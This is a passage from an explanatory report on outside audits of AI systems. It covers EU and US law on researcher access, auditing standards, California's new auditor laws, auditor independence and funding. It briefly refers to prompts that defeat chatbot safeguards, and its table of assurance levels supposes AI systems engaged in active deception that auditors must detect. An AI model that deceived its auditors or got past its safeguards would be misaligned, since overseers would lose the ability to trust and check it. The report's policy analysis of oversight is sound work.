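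The Commission approved an action plan from X in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is also challenging the fine in court with the US government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's binding commitments of 30 November 2026. These concern users' reports and complaints, so they do not appear to resolve the finding on research access.

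Researchers may not be able to enforce Article 40 themselves, because the case law has not settled whether individuals can sue platforms for breaches of the DSA (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The law's reach is still growing. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the deadline for it to comply with the additional duties is the end of December (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*).

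### Computer-misuse law in the United States

American researchers have no equivalent of Article 40, and for years they risked prosecution for breaking a website's terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization" or to exceed one's authorized access. Many sites forbid false accounts, which auditors need to submit applications that differ only in the applicant's race or sex.

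In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers who planned to test hiring websites with invented job seekers challenged the Act as a violation of free speech. The researchers still in the case by 2020 were Wilson and Mislove, who also examined pymetrics's software. That year, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a public website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under the Act, and so dismissed the case without deciding the constitutional question. The ruling does not bind other courts or prevent a website's owner from suing for breach of contract.

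The Supreme Court narrowed the Act for the whole country in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can put information off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

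The Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. This policy does not clearly cover research on discrimination, and the department can change it. Companies can still bring civil claims under the Act, and states can still enforce their own computer-crime laws.

### Contracts and copyright

Contract law is now a more practical threat to outside auditors than anti-hacking law. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. An academic might face much smaller damages, but defending a lawsuit costs money even if the academic wins.

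Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. The exemption for security research does not clearly cover tests for bias, so a petitioner requested an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, and the Justice Department supported the request.

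The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office accepted that the research mattered but concluded that researchers' main problems came from companies' control of their own services, such as their power to suspend accounts. An exemption would not solve those problems. The office also doubted that common techniques, such as writing prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, counted as bypassing an access control. The refusal did not make such research illegal, but a court could still decide that these techniques do bypass an access control. The next exemptions are due in 2027.

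### How companies have stopped outside research

In August 2021 Facebook stopped a study at New York University without going to court, by disabling the researchers' accounts. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for targeting them. Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, replied that the settlement did not forbid exceptions for good-faith research.

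The same summer, the German group AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram's feed that relied on about 1,500 volunteers. The group said Facebook had threatened it with "more formal engagement", but Facebook denied threatening to sue. Facebook again argued that the project captured other people's posts without their consent.

The privacy argument has some force, since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic whose quiz app also collected information about people's friends. But a company can also invoke privacy to stop research that could embarrass it. Its motive is easier to judge by whether it offers researchers a safer way to answer the same question. In a related point about Article 40, Weller said that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to customers.

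X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group used scraped posts to report on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed. A smaller group might have withdrawn its report once sued.

### Safe harbours and regulator-arranged access

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour, in which AI companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and disclose dangerous flaws responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts, and an independent body would approve researchers or hear their appeals.

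The main objection to legal protection for outside auditors is that someone who misuses a model can claim to be doing research. Requiring independent approval would reduce this risk but exclude some legitimate auditors. A company's voluntary promise to protect good-faith research lets the company decide what counts as good faith and does not bind prosecutors. Some AI companies already make such promises for security research but often leave out studies of bias.

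The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have had the National Science Foundation review research proposals and would have required platforms to supply data for the approved ones. A 2021 draft also protected journalists and researchers who collected public data with privacy safeguards. Senators introduced the bill in 2022 and 2023, and both times it lapsed. Opponents worry about leaks and about a government body choosing which questions researchers may ask. The risk of leaks is easier to address, for instance with the secure computing environments that Article 40 allows.

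The EU has adopted regulator-arranged access through Article 40, but no request had been approved by September 2026, so the system was still unproven. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create an access scheme for researchers, but Boutopoulou was still arguing for better access in September 2026. In the United States, Congress has enacted neither a general safe harbour nor regulator-arranged access, so an uninvited auditor still has to weigh the risk of a lawsuit for each method of collecting data.

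## Who may act as auditor: standards, registration and independence

In most places anyone can work as an AI auditor, and few readers of an audit report can check the work behind it. Older industries deal with this through a chain of trust. A standard sets out what the auditee must do, an auditor checks whether the auditee does it, and an accreditation body checks whether the auditor is competent and impartial. Most AI audits lack at least one link:

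| Audit | Standard | Who audits | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI management certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | An accreditation body, which can apply ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Quality management for high-risk AI in the EU | EN 18286 | Usually the provider itself | Nobody beforehand, unless the system needs a notified body |
| New York City hiring audit | The city's rules | An auditor the employer or software vendor hires | Nobody beforehand |
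| Covered AI audit in California from 2029 | State law and any suitable industry standards | A registered auditor | A state agency, mainly after complaints |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body to examine them.

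ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that this new market needed its own competence criteria for auditors. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to judge certifiers (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*, 2025). IEC (2025) classes the certification as a third-party activity, although the organisation being certified normally chooses and pays the certifier.

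The certificate provides little information about error rates because it covers the organisation rather than any particular model. Suppose a bank uses 40 models, one of which has the earlier 8-point gap in false positive rates, and the certifier examines the files of five models picked at random. The sample has a 12.5% chance of including the unfair model. Even if it does, the certifier mainly checks whether the bank followed its procedures, and the bank could follow them and still keep the model. A certificate is some evidence that the bank would notice such a gap, but finding the size of the gap requires measuring it.

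### The European harmonised standards

In the EU, following a standard can have legal effect. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the Act accurately, submits its reference to the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard then benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume they meet the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

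CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Estonian standards body EVS links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns procedures. On its own, it does not exempt the maker of a face-recognition system from using a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards for other requirements, such as data quality and accuracy.

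Several of the other standards were still drafts in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May, and the drafts on logging and cybersecurity were at a similar stage in July. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the consultation of national members ended positively. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the consultation are then held for the next version. This exceptional measure makes standards more likely to be ready before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, but a standard could gain legal effect with weaknesses reviewers have already pointed out.

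### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Unlike the Illinois Act, neither law requires any company to be audited.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | State designation of "independent verification organizations" | A public registry of AI auditors |
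| Main date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registry and ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 |
| Who must take part | Nobody | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
| Test of competence | Criteria the agency has yet to write | No entry test, but auditors must assign competent staff |
| Payment by the auditee | Allowed at reasonable market rates, if it does not depend on the result | Reasonable payment allowed |
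| Reporting | Yearly report on methods and funding to the agency and legislature | Audit report to the auditee |

The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a misleading application or a lapse in cybersecurity. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

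Under the law, California will designate expert auditors but will not decide how safe a system must be. Its supporters first proposed a much broader law. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, written by an advocate of the idea, describes a model in which the government sets safety standards, licensed organisations check AI systems against them, and companies that volunteer gain legal clarity. An earlier version of SB 813 would have required the state to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, but in August the legislature removed that requirement, along with a commission that GovBuddy's summary still describes.

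The legal benefit is also modest. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a patient sued the maker of a diagnostic model that missed a tumour, the maker could present an audit as evidence of care, and the patient could reply that the auditor never tested the model on that kind of tumour. The clause does not require the auditor to be a designated organisation, and it leaves open what a court may infer if there was no audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen under this clause if courts gave much weight to shallow audits.

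AB 1405 regulates auditors more closely. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the agency their contact details, certifications and procedures, which the agency publishes. Auditors may redact trade secrets from the procedures. Each audit report must describe the evidence, any faults and possible remedies, and anything the auditor could not examine. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years and may not punish employees who report violations to the authorities. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards.

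### Which audits AB 1405 covers

A covered AI audit assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of the definition, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, covered only audits that a state statute required. The final definition can include voluntary audits. For example, California already requires the largest AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an auditor whom a developer hires to check that it does will probably have to register, even though no state law requires the audit.

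The ban covers anyone who conducts a covered audit, whether or not they are paid. The law has no exemption for academics or journalists. A university team that reviewed a developer's safety procedures for free, at the developer's request, would probably need to register. SB 813 uses the same definition of a covered audit and lists academic institutions and nonprofits among those that may conduct one.

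The law probably does not cover an audit like ProPublica's, because such an audit compares a system's scores with later events and does not assess the company's internal controls. The law is harder to apply to a newspaper that uses leaked documents to show that a developer ignored its own safety framework. The reporters would be assessing internal controls, but the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", and a newspaper works on its own behalf. A court would probably also reject a reading that required journalists to register before publishing. The agency could remove the doubt by regulation.

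The same definition may exclude some paid work. A consultant who only measures error rates on a hold-out sample could argue that this is not an assessment of internal controls. If the agency agreed, the registry would cover audits of procedures but miss many audits of outcomes. Enforcement is also uncertain. The agency can remove registered auditors and refer them to the attorney general, but the law sets no fine and no procedure for people who never registered.

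### Whether California acted too early

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 in a letter to the bill's author two weeks before the signing. It argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what the auditor should examine. It also argued that official designation might favour some methods too soon, because methods are still developing. The alliance objected that the law does not require applicants to have experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods, although customers and courts may treat a designation as a mark of quality. It also feared that the clause on lawsuits would push companies into buying nominally voluntary audits.

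The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar case against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told a committee that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) independently supports the premise, having found the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc.

Supporters of AB 1405 replied that auditors are already selling their services, partly because of New York City's hiring law, and that nobody regulates companies' tests of their own systems either. According to the legislative analysis reproduced by CalMatters, a flexible law gives the profession room to develop good practice. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which backed the bill, compared registered auditors to the accountants whose work lets people trust financial statements. The comparison is too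 generous, because accountants, unlike registered auditors, must show that they are qualified before they get a licence.

The alliance is right that a designation with weak criteria under SB 813 would mislead people, but the agency has until 2028 to write the criteria and could require accreditation. The alliance would prefer companies to do their own impact assessments, but they would then be checking their own work. The Chamber's point about quality under AB 1405 is harder to answer. The New York auditor who generated applicants' scores with a random number function could presumably register in California by supplying the required information and paying the fee. The auditor would then have to keep the evidence and could lose the registration after a complaint. But under the law the report goes only to the auditee, which has little reason to complain about a favourable result.

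Some auditors want stricter rules for their own trade. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors under the White House accord. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut. Both may well be right, though established firms also gain when rules keep out cheaper competitors.

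### Why it matters who chooses and pays

SB 813 forbids fees that depend on an assessment's result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but an auditor may still hope that a favourable report will bring more work. Raji and colleagues collected evidence of this problem from other industries. Car owners were less likely to return to emissions testing stations that had failed their vehicles. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

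Raji and colleagues also surveyed audits in other fields and found that wherever the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor had to be accredited. They warn that if the auditee also sets the scope and access, and little happens after the report, such an audit may be no different in practice from an internal one.

The simplest remedies restrict relationships between auditors and auditees. AB 1405 bars people from auditing work for which they had significant responsibility at the auditee in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also stopped auditors from joining the auditee within 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, but they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety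 evaluations of the most capable models. They suggest that recent employees could still do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor if a long ban would exclude too many experts.

Other restrictions concern the auditor's income. Accounting firms that hoped to sell a client other services tended to produce worse audits. The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned consulting fees from Enron. AB 1405 forbids auditors to review their own work but has no general ban on selling other services. Some professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. AI auditors would find that limit hard to meet. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, and charged them equal fees, would receive about 17% of its income from each.

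Requiring companies to change auditors regularly has had mixed results. In one study, corrections to published accounts rose in the first two years after a new lead auditor took over, which suggests that new auditors find errors their predecessors missed. But a new auditor has to learn how the company works, which could take a long time at a large platform.

### An oversight board and pooled funding

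Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after Enron's collapse. The board would set rules on independence and discipline auditors who broke them. Financial auditors that the accounting board could inspect produced better audits than those it could not inspect, who mostly worked abroad. This supports the proposal, though countries that kept the inspectors out may differ in other ways. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body with the power to revoke accreditation. Such a board could catch bad audits, but the audited organization would still choose its auditor.

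Pooled funding addresses that problem directly. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the factories they inspected. These auditors were also assigned at random, and others rechecked some of their readings, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the payment source. It is still strong evidence for making all three changes together.

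*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Participating companies could no longer shop for a lenient auditor, but companies could still stay out of the scheme. A large developer could also pressure the clearinghouse by threatening to leave, because its fees would help fund everyone's audits. Compulsory fees would remove this weakness but would need a law.

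Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that a fund must define who qualifies as an independent assessor. Brundage and colleagues mention payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. However, insurers have little reason to look for harms that would never lead to a claim. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model because there is too little evidence, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. Even an unpaid auditor may depend on the auditee, as METR did when it relied on free use of OpenAI's models for its investigation there.

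### Stating how much an auditor could verify

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, and some internal information | Achievable now |
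| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Parts of the model's internals, safety documents, past incidents and staff | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| 3, high | Several years | Full model internals and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Systems, hardware and governance, closely enough to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

The levels make it harder to present a brief check as a thorough one, but they do not make an auditor independent, and a company could still choose a friendly firm for a level 2 audit. At the two lower levels, an auditor may find honest mistakes but is less likely to detect fraud. A hold-out audit that relies on a file from the auditee needs the same warning, even if its confidence interval is narrow, because the interval accounts for sampling error but not false records.
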